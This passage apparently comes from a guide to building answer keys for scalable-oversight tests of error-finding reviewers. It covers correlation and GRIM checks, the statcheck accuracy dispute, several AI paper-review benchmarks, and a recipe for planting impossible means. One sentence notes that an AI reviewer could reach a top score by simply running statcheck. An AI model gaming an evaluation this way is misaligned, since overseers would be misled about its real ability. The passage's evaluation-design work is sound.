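A printed .60 is a closer case. It fails the plain formula because it is below .62, but rounding could explain it. A printed .90 may stand for .895, and if both of the other correlations are .895, the lower limit drops to .602. A printed .60 may stand for anything up to .605, so all three values can be true together. As with means, an experimenter should choose cases that fail by a wide margin. A printed value of .57 or less would be impossible even if the authors had cut off decimals or always rounded up.

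SAS's *When is a correlation matrix not a correlation matrix?*, by the statistician Rick Wicklin, uses the same numbers for an analyst who forecasts correlations of .6, .9 and .9 between three currencies. It puts the rule in another form:

*r*₁₂² + *r*₁₃² + *r*₂₃² − 2*r*₁₂*r*₁₃*r*₂₃ ≤ 1.

The left side comes to 1.008, so the forecast is invalid. Rounding can't explain this, because the analyst chose these exact numbers. If an article printed the same three values as rounded results, they would pass easily, because .9 could then stand for .85 and the lower limit would be about .45.

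### Testing the whole table

With four or more variables, every set of three can pass even though the full set of correlations is impossible. The general test uses the correlation matrix, a square table of each variable's correlation with every other, with 1s on the diagonal.

The test depends on the fact that a variance can't be negative. If each variable is in standard units, with a variance of 1, the correlations determine the variance of any weighted sum of the variables. Take the impossible set with *r*₁₂ = .40 and the other two at .90. Adding variables 1 and 2 and subtracting 1.8 times variable 3 gives a variance of

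1 + 1 + 1.8² + 2(.40) − 2(1.8)(.90) − 2(1.8)(.90) = −0.44.

No data can produce that.

Statistics software can calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, so nobody has to guess the weights. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest variance that any weighted sum can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. A valid correlation matrix therefore has no negative eigenvalues. For the set with .40, the smallest eigenvalue is −.088.

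Four standardized variables that all correlate at −.40 with one another show why testing sets of three isn't enough. Each set of three passes, and the sum of its variables has a variance of 3 + 6(−.40) = 0.6. But the sum of all four would have a variance of 4 + 12(−.40) = −0.8, which is impossible. The more variables there are, the weaker the negative correlation they all share has to be.

SAS also gives a test based on the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues and must not be negative. This test is enough for three variables, but a larger table can have two negative eigenvalues and still have a positive determinant, so it's safer to check the eigenvalues themselves.

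Rounding can push the smallest eigenvalue of a correct table slightly below zero. Rounding to two decimals shifts it by at most .005 × (k − 1) for k variables, or .01 for three. The set with .60 has a smallest eigenvalue of −.008, which is within that limit, while −.088 is far outside it. For 20 variables the limit is .095, so a value between −.095 and zero doesn't show whether the table is possible. SAS mentions an algorithm by Nick Higham that finds the closest valid correlation matrix. If all the correlations in that matrix round to the printed ones, the table is possible.

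These errors are useful for testing oversight because no single number looks wrong. A correlation of .40 is unremarkable, and a reader has to compare it with two others to see the problem. A table of 20 variables has 190 correlations and 1,140 sets of three variables to check.

### Correlations from different people

The limits apply only if all the correlations come from the same people. When some answers are missing, SAS's correlation procedure by default uses everyone who answered both questions in a pair, so each correlation may describe a slightly different group. In the extreme case, three separate groups answer questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, and any combination of the three correlations is possible.

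Even a few missing answers can matter, because a few extreme values can change a correlation a lot. A note that gives a range of sample sizes, such as "N = 180–200", is enough reason to leave a table out of an answer key. According to SAS, robust correlations, which give extreme values less weight, can also break the rule. The safest tables come with a statement that the analysis excluded everyone with a missing answer and used ordinary correlations.

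### The ceiling set by unreliable measurement

Measurement noise sets a softer limit. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and researchers often estimate it by measuring the same people twice. If the noise in two measures is unrelated, the correlation one should expect is

*r* observed = *r* true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

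Since the true correlation can't exceed 1, the square root acts as a ceiling.

Vul, Harris, Winkielman and Pashler made this argument famous in 2009 with *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They estimated the reliability of personality questionnaires at about .8 and that of brain-scan measures at about .7, which limits the expected correlation between the two to about .75. Published correlations were often higher. They blamed the common practice of searching the brain for the spots that correlated best with the questionnaire and reporting the correlation at only those spots.

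The article drew several replies the same year. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager objected that it misdescribed how researchers had analysed the scans. Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were too high but attributed this more to small samples, in which only a very large correlation can reach significance.

The ceiling is also a weaker check in small samples, because it holds only on average and a single sample can exceed it. If the correlation in the whole population is .75, a sample of 16 people will give one above .85 about one time in six. With 100 people, that happens about three times in a thousand. The reliabilities are also estimates, often from other groups of people, and the noise in the two measures may be related. For example, someone who fills in two questionnaires on the same bad day may score low on both.

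Some researchers estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. With a ceiling of .75, an observed .80 becomes 1.07, so the rule that no correlation exceeds 1 doesn't apply to corrected values. An observed correlation above the ceiling doesn't prove an error, but a reviewer can reasonably question it, and the experimenter shouldn't score that as a false alarm.

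## What a failed check proves

The developers of statcheck tested their program in 2017, and a table in their study failed a consistency check. The table sorted 685 test results into four groups that add up to 689: 47 rightly flagged, 5 wrongly flagged, 632 rightly passed and 5 wrongly passed. In *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, Pleunes (2025) recalculated the table's percentages, concluded that there had been only one wrong flag, and contacted the developers, who corrected the number.

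The addition proves that the printed numbers cannot all be true as described. It doesn't prove that the count of wrong flags is the faulty number, since 628 rightly passed results would also have given the correct total. The percentages and the developers' reply were needed to settle that. The addition also doesn't prove that the study's conclusion is wrong, and it wasn't. With fewer wrong flags, statcheck looked slightly better than before.

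A failed consistency check proves only that the numbers conflict, not which one is wrong. An experimenter who writes "wrong *p*-value" in the answer key claims more than the check showed, and will mark down a reviewer who blames the test statistic instead, even though that reviewer could be right. The answer key should list all the conflicting numbers.

A paper can also pass the check and still draw the wrong conclusion. The statcheck manual gives the example of a "significant difference" with *t*(99) = 1.95, *p* = .05. The recomputed *p* is .054, which rounds to .05, so the numbers agree. But .054 is above the usual .05 threshold, so the difference is not significant.

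### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

Even the claim that the numbers conflict holds only if the checker has understood how the authors produced them. GRIM, for instance, needs whole-number data. Ten people can't have a mean age of 34.27 if the researchers recorded completed years, but they can if a program calculated each age from a date of birth. According to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, commenters on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, often overlook this.

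One example in the commentary is a study of EMDR, a psychotherapy that uses eye movements, as a treatment for depression. Ten patients had a mean of 56.47 on a symptom checklist. Checklist totals are usually whole numbers, so the mean of ten should have at most one decimal place, and 56.47 fails GRIM. The example also includes a quality-of-life index. If the researchers weighted or rescaled the answers to produce it, GRIM doesn't apply and a failure isn't evidence of an error.

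A check can also fail because the reported sample size differs from the number of people who answered. In the Kool-Aid example, 28 students could not have a mean rating of 5.19. If one of them skipped the question, the other 27 could, because 140/27 is 5.185. Wrong or missing sample sizes also explained most of the cases that Brown and Heathers confirmed with data.

Scales that average several ratings have caused a public dispute. Wisman and Shrira reported experiments suggesting that men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic, Sakaluk, applied GRIM-style checks as if each man had given one whole-number rating of attractiveness, and found several means impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings per odour, such as pleasantness and sexiness. Once these extra ratings were counted, some of the means Sakaluk had flagged were possible.

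Weighted means fail for a different reason. Suppose three men in a survey have a mean of 3.33 and seven women a mean of 4.14. The plain mean of all ten is 3.90. If the researchers count each sex as half the population, they report 3.74, which is correct but impossible as a plain mean of ten whole numbers. Adjusting means for age or income with a statistical model causes the same problem, and authors may mention the adjustment only in a note under the table.

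A correct *p*-value can fail the check if the test was one-tailed. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, gives *t*(58) = 1.91, *p* < .05 as an example of an inconsistency, since the recomputed *p* is .06. If the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference and used a one-tailed test, *p* would be .03 and the reported result would be correct. Statcheck searches for words such as "one-tailed", but this doesn't help when the difference is in the opposite direction from the prediction. Researchers who predicted an increase and found an equally large decrease would correctly report *t*(58) = −1.91, *p* = .97, and statcheck would flag it. Felix Thoemmes pointed this out, according to the statcheck manual.

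Corrections for multiple tests cause similar trouble. Researchers who run several tests are more likely to get a significant result by chance, and the Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Many authors instead multiply each *p*-value by that number. With three tests, "*t*(28) = 2.76, *p* = .01" becomes "*t*(28) = 2.76, *p* = .03", where the *p*-value no longer matches the *t*-value. Nuijten and Polanin recommend dividing the threshold because this keeps the reported numbers consistent.

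Another correction applies when researchers measure the same people under three or more conditions. The standard *F*-test assumes sphericity, meaning that the difference between two conditions varies across people by the same amount for every pair of conditions. When the data violate this assumption, the Greenhouse–Geisser correction multiplies both degrees of freedom by a factor below 1, which usually raises *p*. For example, *F*(2, 40) = 3.50 gives *p* = .040, but a factor of .60 reduces the degrees of freedom to 1.2 and 24 and raises *p* to .067. If the authors report the corrected *p* with the original degrees of freedom, statcheck reports a decision error even though their conclusion is right.

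The developers examined such cases in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the study with the faulty table. In articles selected for the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, 66 of 198 inconsistencies were associated with it. The count was 14 of 73 for the similar Huynh–Feldt correction and 17 of 184 for Bonferroni, and none were associated with the two other corrections for multiple tests. Across all five corrections, the share was 12%, and the developers concluded that corrections do not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology. That seems right for the literature as a whole, but an experimenter who picks papers with repeated measurements could find that a third of the flags are false.

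### The dispute over statcheck

The argument about how far to trust statcheck began in 2016, after Chris Hartgerink, one of the researchers behind the large psychology count, posted the program's reports on PubPeer in a separate project. The board of the German Psychological Society objected that nobody knew how accurate the program was and that false flags could damage reputations. It advised against using statcheck in scientific articles or public postings. In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) answered that they had compared the program with manual checks, that they knew of no bug that noticeably affected their estimates, and that no diagnostic tool is completely accurate.

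For the 2017 study, the developers ran statcheck on 48 articles in which Jelte Wicherts, a co-author of the study, and two colleagues had earlier coded 1,120 significant results by hand. The program recognised 685 of them (61%), and its accuracy on those was between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on the settings and on what counted as an error. Nuijten cites these figures in arguing that statcheck, like a spellchecker, can be useful without being perfect. The statcheck website still gives the same accuracy range.

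Thomas Schmidt read the same data very differently. Schmidt had already complained, in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), that the program can't handle corrected *p*-values. A comment under Nuijten's article sets out Schmidt's later calculation. With the search for one-tailed tests switched on, statcheck produced 29 hits, 19 false alarms and 5 misses, which gives a precision of 29/48, or 60%. It also failed to recognise 435 results. If 5% of those were inconsistent, the same rate as among the recognised results, it missed another 22. That brings the misses to 27 and the detection rate to 29/56, or 52%.

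The accuracy figure hides this because most published results are consistent. On Schmidt's counts the program classifies 95.9% of the 1,120 results correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would manage 95.0%. (The comment says 95.4%, which doesn't follow from its own counts.)

Much of the disagreement comes down to 18 results. In seven, the authors had printed "*p* = .000", and in eleven they had applied a Huynh–Feldt correction but printed the original degrees of freedom. The hand-coded key treated all 18 as correct. The developers also scored the program against a stricter key that treated them as errors. These are the counts for the 685 recognised results:

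| Key | One-tailed search | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | off | 34 | 26 | 0 | 57% |
| Original | on | 29 | 19 | 5 | 60% |
| Strict | off | 52 | 8 | 0 | 87% |
| Strict | on | 47 | 1 | 5 | 98% |

Neither key is quite right for testing oversight. Reporting a *p*-value as .000 is a trivial fault, and a corrected *p*-value can be accurate if the article mentions the correction. Leaving out all 18 of these cases gives 29 hits and one false alarm, a precision of 97%. Schmidt's figure for false alarms is therefore too high for a key that excludes them.

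Even with the strict key, the same method gives an estimated detection rate of only 55%, because statcheck can't read so many of the results. The sample also contains too few decision errors to say much about how well statcheck detects them. With the one-tailed search on, it found seven of the eight and raised no false alarms, but the sample contained only results reported as significant.

Böschen (2024) later broadened the criticism in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, testing the program on 187 invented results. Statcheck misread *R*², a measure of how well a statistical model fits, as a chi-squared statistic and reported a decision error. It also skipped results with a semicolon before *p* or a comma in a large number such as 1,234. Böschen advises against using statcheck at all and has written a rival tool that recognised all 187 results.

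Invented results can show what goes wrong but not how often it happens in real articles. The more serious objection to using statcheck as an answer key is that it skips results it can't read, so a paper without flags may have barely been checked. Böschen raises this objection to Nuijten and Wicherts's finding that errors fell at journals that adopted statcheck, since some manuscripts may have passed because the program did not recognise their results.

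### How a wrong key distorts the scores

Suppose an experimenter runs statcheck on the 1,120 results and uses its flags as the answer key. By Schmidt's counts, the key lists 48 errors, of which 29 are real, while the articles contain 56 real errors. A perfect reviewer flags all 56 and nothing else. Another reviewer runs statcheck and copies its output.

| Reviewer | Detection rate by this key | Precision by this key | True detection rate | True precision |
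|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies statcheck | 100% | 100% | 52% | 60% |

The better reviewer scores far lower. Scoring against this key also understates improvement. A reviewer who finds a random 80% of the real errors and raises no false alarms would score about 48% for detection, while a perfect reviewer would score only about 60%. This is a particular problem for research on scalable oversight, which needs to recognise supervisors who are better than the existing tools. An AI reviewer that can run code could also get the highest score by installing and running statcheck.

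Even an answer key that is 99% accurate can understate a reviewer's detection rate, because real errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,050 results are wrong, and the key lists all 50 but also mislabels 1% of the correct results as errors. The key then lists 60 errors, so a perfect reviewer, who flags only the 50 real ones, gets a detection rate of 83%.

Hand-coded keys have faults too. Pleunes wrote a script that used a language model to extract results from 40 of the articles in the statcheck study. The key listed 869 results and the script found 805 of them, or 92.6%. Of the 64 it missed, 45 had no printed *p*-value, five were repeats and one was a number that the coders had converted from a different test. None of these 51 belonged in the key under its own rules. The script found 98.4% of the remaining results, as well as five that the coders had overlooked.

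Pleunes's corrections were reasonable, but every deleted entry was one the script had missed, so the deletions could only raise the script's score. An experimenter who needs to correct an answer key should apply the same rules to every entry, preferably before seeing any reviewer's answers.

### Grading the labels

No experimenter can get the raw data for every paper, but the key can record how strong the evidence for each entry is. One way to do this is as follows:

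1. **Compute.** Run the check and save the printed numbers, the program's version and its settings. Label each failure "computed". Mark anything the program could not read as "not checked", never as correct.
2. **Check the assumptions by hand.** Two people separately read the methods section and the notes under the tables. For a mean, they look up how the researchers recorded the data, how many answers each person gave, how many people contributed to that particular mean, and whether anyone weighted or adjusted it. For a *p*-value, they look for one-tailed tests and corrections. If nothing explains the failure, the label becomes "hand-checked".
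3. **Look for confirmation.** A published correction, a reply from the authors or the raw data can show which number was wrong. Only then does the label become "confirmed".
4. **Score each grade separately.**

If the paper doesn't show whether an assumption holds, the entry should stay at "computed", with the condition written beside it. The commentary on GRIM recommends wording such as "if the variable was integer-scored and N is correct". It also warns that a single failed test doesn't prove fabrication. This procedure doesn't show whether a mistake was deliberate.

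The experimenter should also look at what each confirmation establishes. The journal retracted the self-esteem trial with means of 5.67 and 5.77, which fail only under some rounding rules, after concerns about the data and *p*-values. A retraction on those grounds doesn't show whether the two means were wrong or the authors had cut off a decimal, so those entries should stay at "computed". A paper's conclusion may still hold despite a confirmed decision error if other tests support it, so scoring judgements about conclusions requires a separate answer key.

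There will probably be few confirmed entries. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues reported that writing to authors about errors had not led to any documented corrections, so the main result will usually have to be based on the hand-checked entries.

Scoring hand-checked and computed errors separately can reveal faults in the answer key. If a reviewer finds 90% of the hand-checked errors but only 55% of the computed ones, the computed ones may be harder to find, or many may not be real errors. Manually checking the assumptions behind 50 randomly chosen computed entries would show which.

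## Choosing the papers: natural errors and planted errors

Confirmed natural errors are scarce, because someone has to notice each one and the authors usually have to admit it. An experimenter who needs hundreds of errors can plant them instead, and then knows where each one is. Natural errors are more realistic, but a paper with one known error may contain others that nobody has listed, and a language model may have read about the correction during training. Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes researchers make, and the edit can leave traces that reveal it.

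Researchers have built sizeable test sets of both natural and planted errors. None of those described here is mainly about statistics, so they are more useful for their methods than as ready-made tests.

### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) presented SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors. The researchers started from about 14,000 withdrawn preprints and a large collection of PubPeer comments. They used a language model to select the roughly 27,000 comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper. They then dropped older papers and errors that a reader could find only with outside material, such as another paper's images, which left 273 candidates. Finally, they kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that were still visible in the archived PDF. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

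Requiring an admission of error makes the answer key reliable but leaves little material. Only four of the errors are misused or misreported statistics, while 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures and 18 are mismatches between text, tables and figures.

The tested models, all from early 2025, listed every error they could find and its location. A flag counted as correct if its location matched the key and another model judged that both descriptions meant the same error. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched the key. The 6.1% is probably too low, because Son and colleagues treated the key as complete, so a flag on a real but unlisted error counted as false. They considered such cases very unlikely, but when Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran an AI checker on 60 randomly chosen AI papers,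 people confirmed 263 of its flags as real mistakes, more than four per paper, and rated 86 as substantive.

Son and colleagues ran each model eight times and report that the models rarely found the same errors again. By a slightly different count, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. Four runs would have found only 18.4% if each had found the same errors, and about 56% if every error had had an independent 18.4% chance of being found in each run. The actual 37.8% lies in between, so o3 found some errors fairly dependably and others by luck. One run per paper is therefore a poor measure of an AI reviewer.

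Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, accepted a looser answer key to get a larger set of papers. They used authors' comments on papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. Of 6,018 papers withdrawn for critical errors, a language model kept the 2,190 whose comments named the error. The researchers then read these and removed duplicates, stock phrases and errors undetectable from the manuscript, such as bugs in unpublished code. That left 1,225 papers, of which they used 245 for testing. Only ten of the 245 come from outside mathematics, physics and computer science.

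Each model could report up to five problems per paper. Two of the tested models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (in a later version), also acted as judges. A model scored a hit only if both judges agreed that one of its problems was exactly the error in the author's comment. o3 again did best, scoring 48.2% when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the LaTeX source, the text file from which the PDF is made. It was partly judging its own answers, but it also came first when only Gemini's verdicts counted.

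o3 found about half the errors here and a fifth in SPOT, although both sets draw on the same collection of withdrawn papers. SPOT's duplicated figures explain part of the gap, since o3 found none of them in four tries. The strictness of the judging can matter even more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, o3's 48.2% would have been 80.4%. Gemini once accepted a match on the grounds that an unnumbered equation was "extremely likely" to be the equation 13 in the author's comment.

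### What a model may have read before

Training-data contamination means that a model's training data includes the test material. The papers in Zhang and Abernethy's set date from 2007 to 2024, so the tested models could have been trained on many of them. Zhang and Abernethy switched off web search because a model might find the withdrawal comments online, and argued that models rarely memorise individual documents. They still recommended using newer papers in future.

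Contamination can also make a natural error harder to find, because a model trained on a paper but not on its retraction notice may have learned the paper's claims as facts. A model trained on both may already know the answer. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public training collection of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

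A correction on the web doesn't necessarily help a model either. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law without saying which was which. The models picked the corrected wording 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. But these were not the strongest models of 2026, and a withdrawal comment that names the mistake would reveal more than corrected wording alone.

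When an error is planted, the model may remember the original paper. It can then spot the changed number from memory and get credit for analysis it didn't do. Papers newer than the training data avoid both kinds of contamination, but few of them have confirmed natural errors, because corrections and retractions take time.

### Errors planted by models and by experts

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed a paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. In a fresh session, the same model looked for the error it had planted, and the researchers discarded every error it found. 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's remained after this and other filters. Taking one error per paper from each model gave 713 paper-error pairs. People checked 118 of the planted errors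 and judged 110 valid.

The models tested, all from 2025, returned up to ten suspicious passages per paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best. It listed the planted error 39.1% of the time but ranked it first only 9.0% of the time, so a supervisor with time to check only one passage per paper would get very little help from the model.

These percentages describe errors that another session of a model had already missed, so they are a poor measure of how many ordinary errors GPT-5 would find. A model that misses an error once may still find it later. GPT-5 later found 30.9% of the surviving errors that it had planted itself, although the final test also used more lenient scoring.

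*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) planted many errors in each paper instead of one. It used 220 papers from the oral sessions of three AI conferences. Eight models each made their own corrupted versions, with 10 to 20 errors per paper, of which more than ten on average passed quality control. Another model, GPT-5.1, matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. On 46 of the papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in a single reading, and about 62% when it read each paper section by section with a summary of the whole.

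Planting many errors in each paper requires fewer papers, but it makes the task less like real checking, because a reader who has found three errors will expect more. It also makes the scores less precise than they would be with the same number of unrelated errors, because errors in the same paper can be related, as the 150 problems in the pizza articles were.

Results from the two benchmarks differ on which model plants the harder errors. GPT-5's errors were harder to find than Gemini's in FLAWS, but the easiest of all in PaperAudit-Bench, probably because the self-check in FLAWS removed far more of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. Tu and colleagues also found that models were often more precise on errors they had planted themselves, so an experimenter shouldn't use the same model to plant errors and to review the papers.

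Each test item in *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark, starts as a research text written by an expert. A specialist then plants a few errors in it and explains why each is wrong. The rules exclude errors that a reader could find just by looking up a fact and errors that make the text incoherent. *SciReview* calls these planted errors "natural errors" because they are plausible. GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average. When any false alarm disqualified a run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%.

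### What 2026 models find

The best result on SPOT has improved a lot, at least for mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them in one pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which splits a paper into parts and has the model examine each in depth, found 26.

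The researchers compare these results with the original 21.1%, but that comparison exaggerates the progress. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the figures on which o3 scored zero. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 had already found 62.6% within four tries. The new test also used a more generous grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. SPOT had also been public for a year by then, so newer models may have trained on its answers.

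Researchers have mostly tested newer models on new sets of planted errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. They ran GPT-5.5 alone and inside OpenAIReview, a program that reviews a paper passage by passage. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, graded by severity, in 30 new preprints.

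| Errors | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT, 29 equation and proof errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% |
| SPOT, the same 29 errors | PAT | 89.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | GPT-5.5 | 59.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 81.1% |
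| *SciReview*, planted by experts | GPT-5.4 | 62% |

These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones probably do better. The errors and judges also differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the reviewers.

The results on numerical errors are the most relevant to a statistical test, and they seem to conflict. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 on its own did worst on small mathematical edits, such as a flipped sign or a changed number, finding 45.8% of them. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the model found about 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning.

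The difference probably comes from how much evidence of the error the paper contains. Zubeldia and colleagues planted numbers that conflict with something else in the paper, such as percentages that add up to more than 100 or an abstract that disagrees with the results. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their own edits by hand and found 33 clearly valid. The doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered claims about results. If a changed number contradicts nothing else in the paper, a reviewer can find it only by luck or by remembering the original number.

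### Whether planted errors behave like natural ones

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested the same review systems on planted and natural errors, and every system did worse on the natural ones. The study used a model to plant contradictions in 257 AI papers and took its natural errors from Zhang and Abernethy's withdrawn papers. The best system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On the withdrawn papers, its reviews matched the author's comment in 16% of cases under a strict rule and 26% under a looser one.

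That doesn't prove that planting made the errors easier to find, because the withdrawn papers are mostly mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers, and some withdrawal comments are too vague to match. But the planted text did contain clues. Raters who read 50 of the contradictions found that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

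Statistical errors avoid much of this problem because an experimenter can plant one by changing a single number in a table, without rewriting any sentences. A short script can choose the new number, so the error doesn't reflect any model's habits of writing or reasoning.

### A recipe for planting impossible means

The following procedure uses the GRIM test:

1. Choose papers that first appeared after the training cutoff of every model in the test, counting earlier preprints of the same work. Xi and colleagues warn that companies don't guarantee that later stages of training keep to the stated cutoff, so a margin of some months is sensible. Litvak took psychology papers in Word format from the repository OSF, which makes changing a number easy.
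2. Run the consistency checks on the original and drop any paper that fails.
3. Find two means of whole-number ratings from groups of different sizes. The paper must state both group sizes, how many ratings each person gave and that nobody's answers are missing. Avoid means that feed into a test statistic, an overall average or another printed result, because changing them would plant a second error.
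4. Make copies with one changed mean each. In some the new mean should be impossible, and in others it should have moved just as far but still be possible. Keep one copy unchanged as the clean control.
5. Search the abstract, text, tables and figures for the old value and change it everywhere. Otherwise the reviewer only has to notice two different numbers for the same thing.
6. Give each impossible copy to two people who know the GRIM test, and ask them to show from that copy alone why the marked mean can't be right. Drop the item if they can't.
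7. Export every copy, including the clean one, with the same software and settings. Remove tracked changes, comments and file history.
8. Block web access during the test, since a reviewer could look up the original, and keep the answer key private. Litvak published everything and accepts that this ends the benchmark's usefulness.

For example, suppose 20 people gave whole-number ratings that averaged 3.45, and another 25 gave whole-number ratings that averaged 3.48. Adding 0.12 to the first mean gives 3.57, which is impossible because the 20 ratings would have to add up to 71.4. Adding 0.12 to the second mean gives 3.60, which is possible because the 25 ratings would add up to 90. Adding 0.15 instead makes the first mean possible and the second impossible, as the table shows.

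| Copy | Mean of 20 people | Mean of 25 people | Total implied by the new mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.45 | 3.48 | – | both possible |
| A | **3.57** | 3.48 | 71.4 | impossible |
| B | 3.45 | **3.60** | 90 | possible |
| C | **3.60** | 3.48 | 72 | possible |
| D | 3.45 | **3.63** | 90.75 | impossible |

Each group's mean is impossible in one copy and possible in another, so a reviewer gains nothing overall by finding one group more suspicious than the other.

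The experimenter should also check the standard deviations. If they are 1.10 for the 20 people and 1.12 for the 25, copies B and C also pass GRIMMER, and some sets of ratings from 1 to 5 would give exactly those figures. With other standard deviations, a change meant to be harmless might produce impossible figures.

Groups of 20 and 25 are convenient because means of 20 or 25 whole numbers have at most two decimals, so the verdict doesn't depend on the rounding method. However, every correct mean of 20 whole numbers, written to two decimals, ends in 0 or 5, so a reader may notice 3.57 in a column of such values without doing any multiplication. The 3.63 in copy D is harder to spot, and the experimenter should report results for the two errors separately. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that models found nearly all of them, which made the test useless for comparing reviewers.

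### What each copy measures

The detection rate is how often a reviewer flags the impossible mean in the copies that contain it. The clean copies show how often a reviewer objects to the same mean when it is unaltered, and how often reviewers raise false alarms in general.

The copies with a possible change show whether reviewers are using something other than arithmetic to detect the edits. Nothing in the paper should contradict the new mean, so a reviewer should flag it no more often than the original one. If flags do increase, the reviewer may remember the original paper or have noticed a trace of the edit. The new mean may also contradict something the experimenter overlooked, such as a sentence that calls the two groups nearly equal, and in that case the experimenter must remove the item.

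Suppose a reviewer flags the mean in question in 60% of the impossible copies, 15% of the possible ones and 5% of the clean ones. Roughly 45 percentage points of the flagging rate come from the arithmetic, and 10 from noticing the edit or remembering the original paper. With 100 separate papers for each kind of changed copy, the margin of error on the 45 points is about 12 points either way. Without the possible copies, the experimenter would have attributed all 55 points to the arithmetic. A human reviewer should see only one copy of each paper, because comparing two would reveal the change.

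Harmless edits have been used before in tests of reasoning. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), Dycke and Gurevych made 931 edited versions of 133 AI papers. The edit broke the support for a claim in 391 versions and left the paper as sound as before in the other 540.

### Adding natural statistical errors

Most of the cases Brown and Heathers confirmed involved a wrong or missing sample size, so a wrong mean with a correct group size isn't the most typical real mistake. An experimenter can imitate the more typical kind by changing the printed group size. If it changes from 20 to 21, a mean of 3.45 is no longer possible, and other means for the same group will often become impossible too. The answer key should then list the group size and all the impossible means.

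In statistics, unlike in proofs and experimental designs, the experimenter can also find candidate natural errors by calculation, using papers posted last week rather than waiting for a retraction. If new preprints contain inconsistencies as often as the psychology articles that statcheck analyzed, a few hundred would supply plenty of candidates that are in no model's training data. Most would never rise above the "hand-checked" grade, and all would be of kinds that the software can detect.

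A set of papers with natural errors is a useful comparison for the planted set. If an oversight method improves detection by a similar amount on both, the planted errors are probably a fair substitute for natural ones of the same type. If it helps only with planted errors, supervisors may be learning to recognise the edits.

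## Running an AI reviewer

To find a statistical error, an AI reviewer has to extract the right numbers, decide whether a check applies to them, do the calculation, and report the result. For the planted mean of 3.57 for 20 people, the reviewer must find 3.57 in a table and the group size somewhere else, learn from the methods section that each person gave one whole-number rating, work out that 3.57 × 20 is 71.4, and mention the problem in its report. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time and the failures are unrelated, the reviewer catches only 66% of such errors.

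The detection rate doesn't show which step the reviewer failed at, but an experimenter can find out by doing one step for it. For instance, if detection rises sharply when the prompt supplies the group sizes and the type of data, the reviewer could already do the arithmetic but was failing to identify those inputs.

### Linking a number to the facts around it

Pleunes wrote two programs that divide the work this way: the script that extends statcheck, and another that automates GRIM. In both, a language model extracts the numbers and judges what they are, and ordinary Python code does the calculation.

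The statcheck script cuts an article into 500-word pieces that overlap by eight words so that no result gets split. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, lists each test's type, statistic, degrees of freedom and *p*-value, and notes whether the test is one-tailed. The script does this three times and keeps the most frequent output, at a cost of less than two cents per article. Of the 805 results that appeared in both its output and the hand-coded key, it classified 99.4% correctly, with 60 correct flags, four false alarms and one miss.

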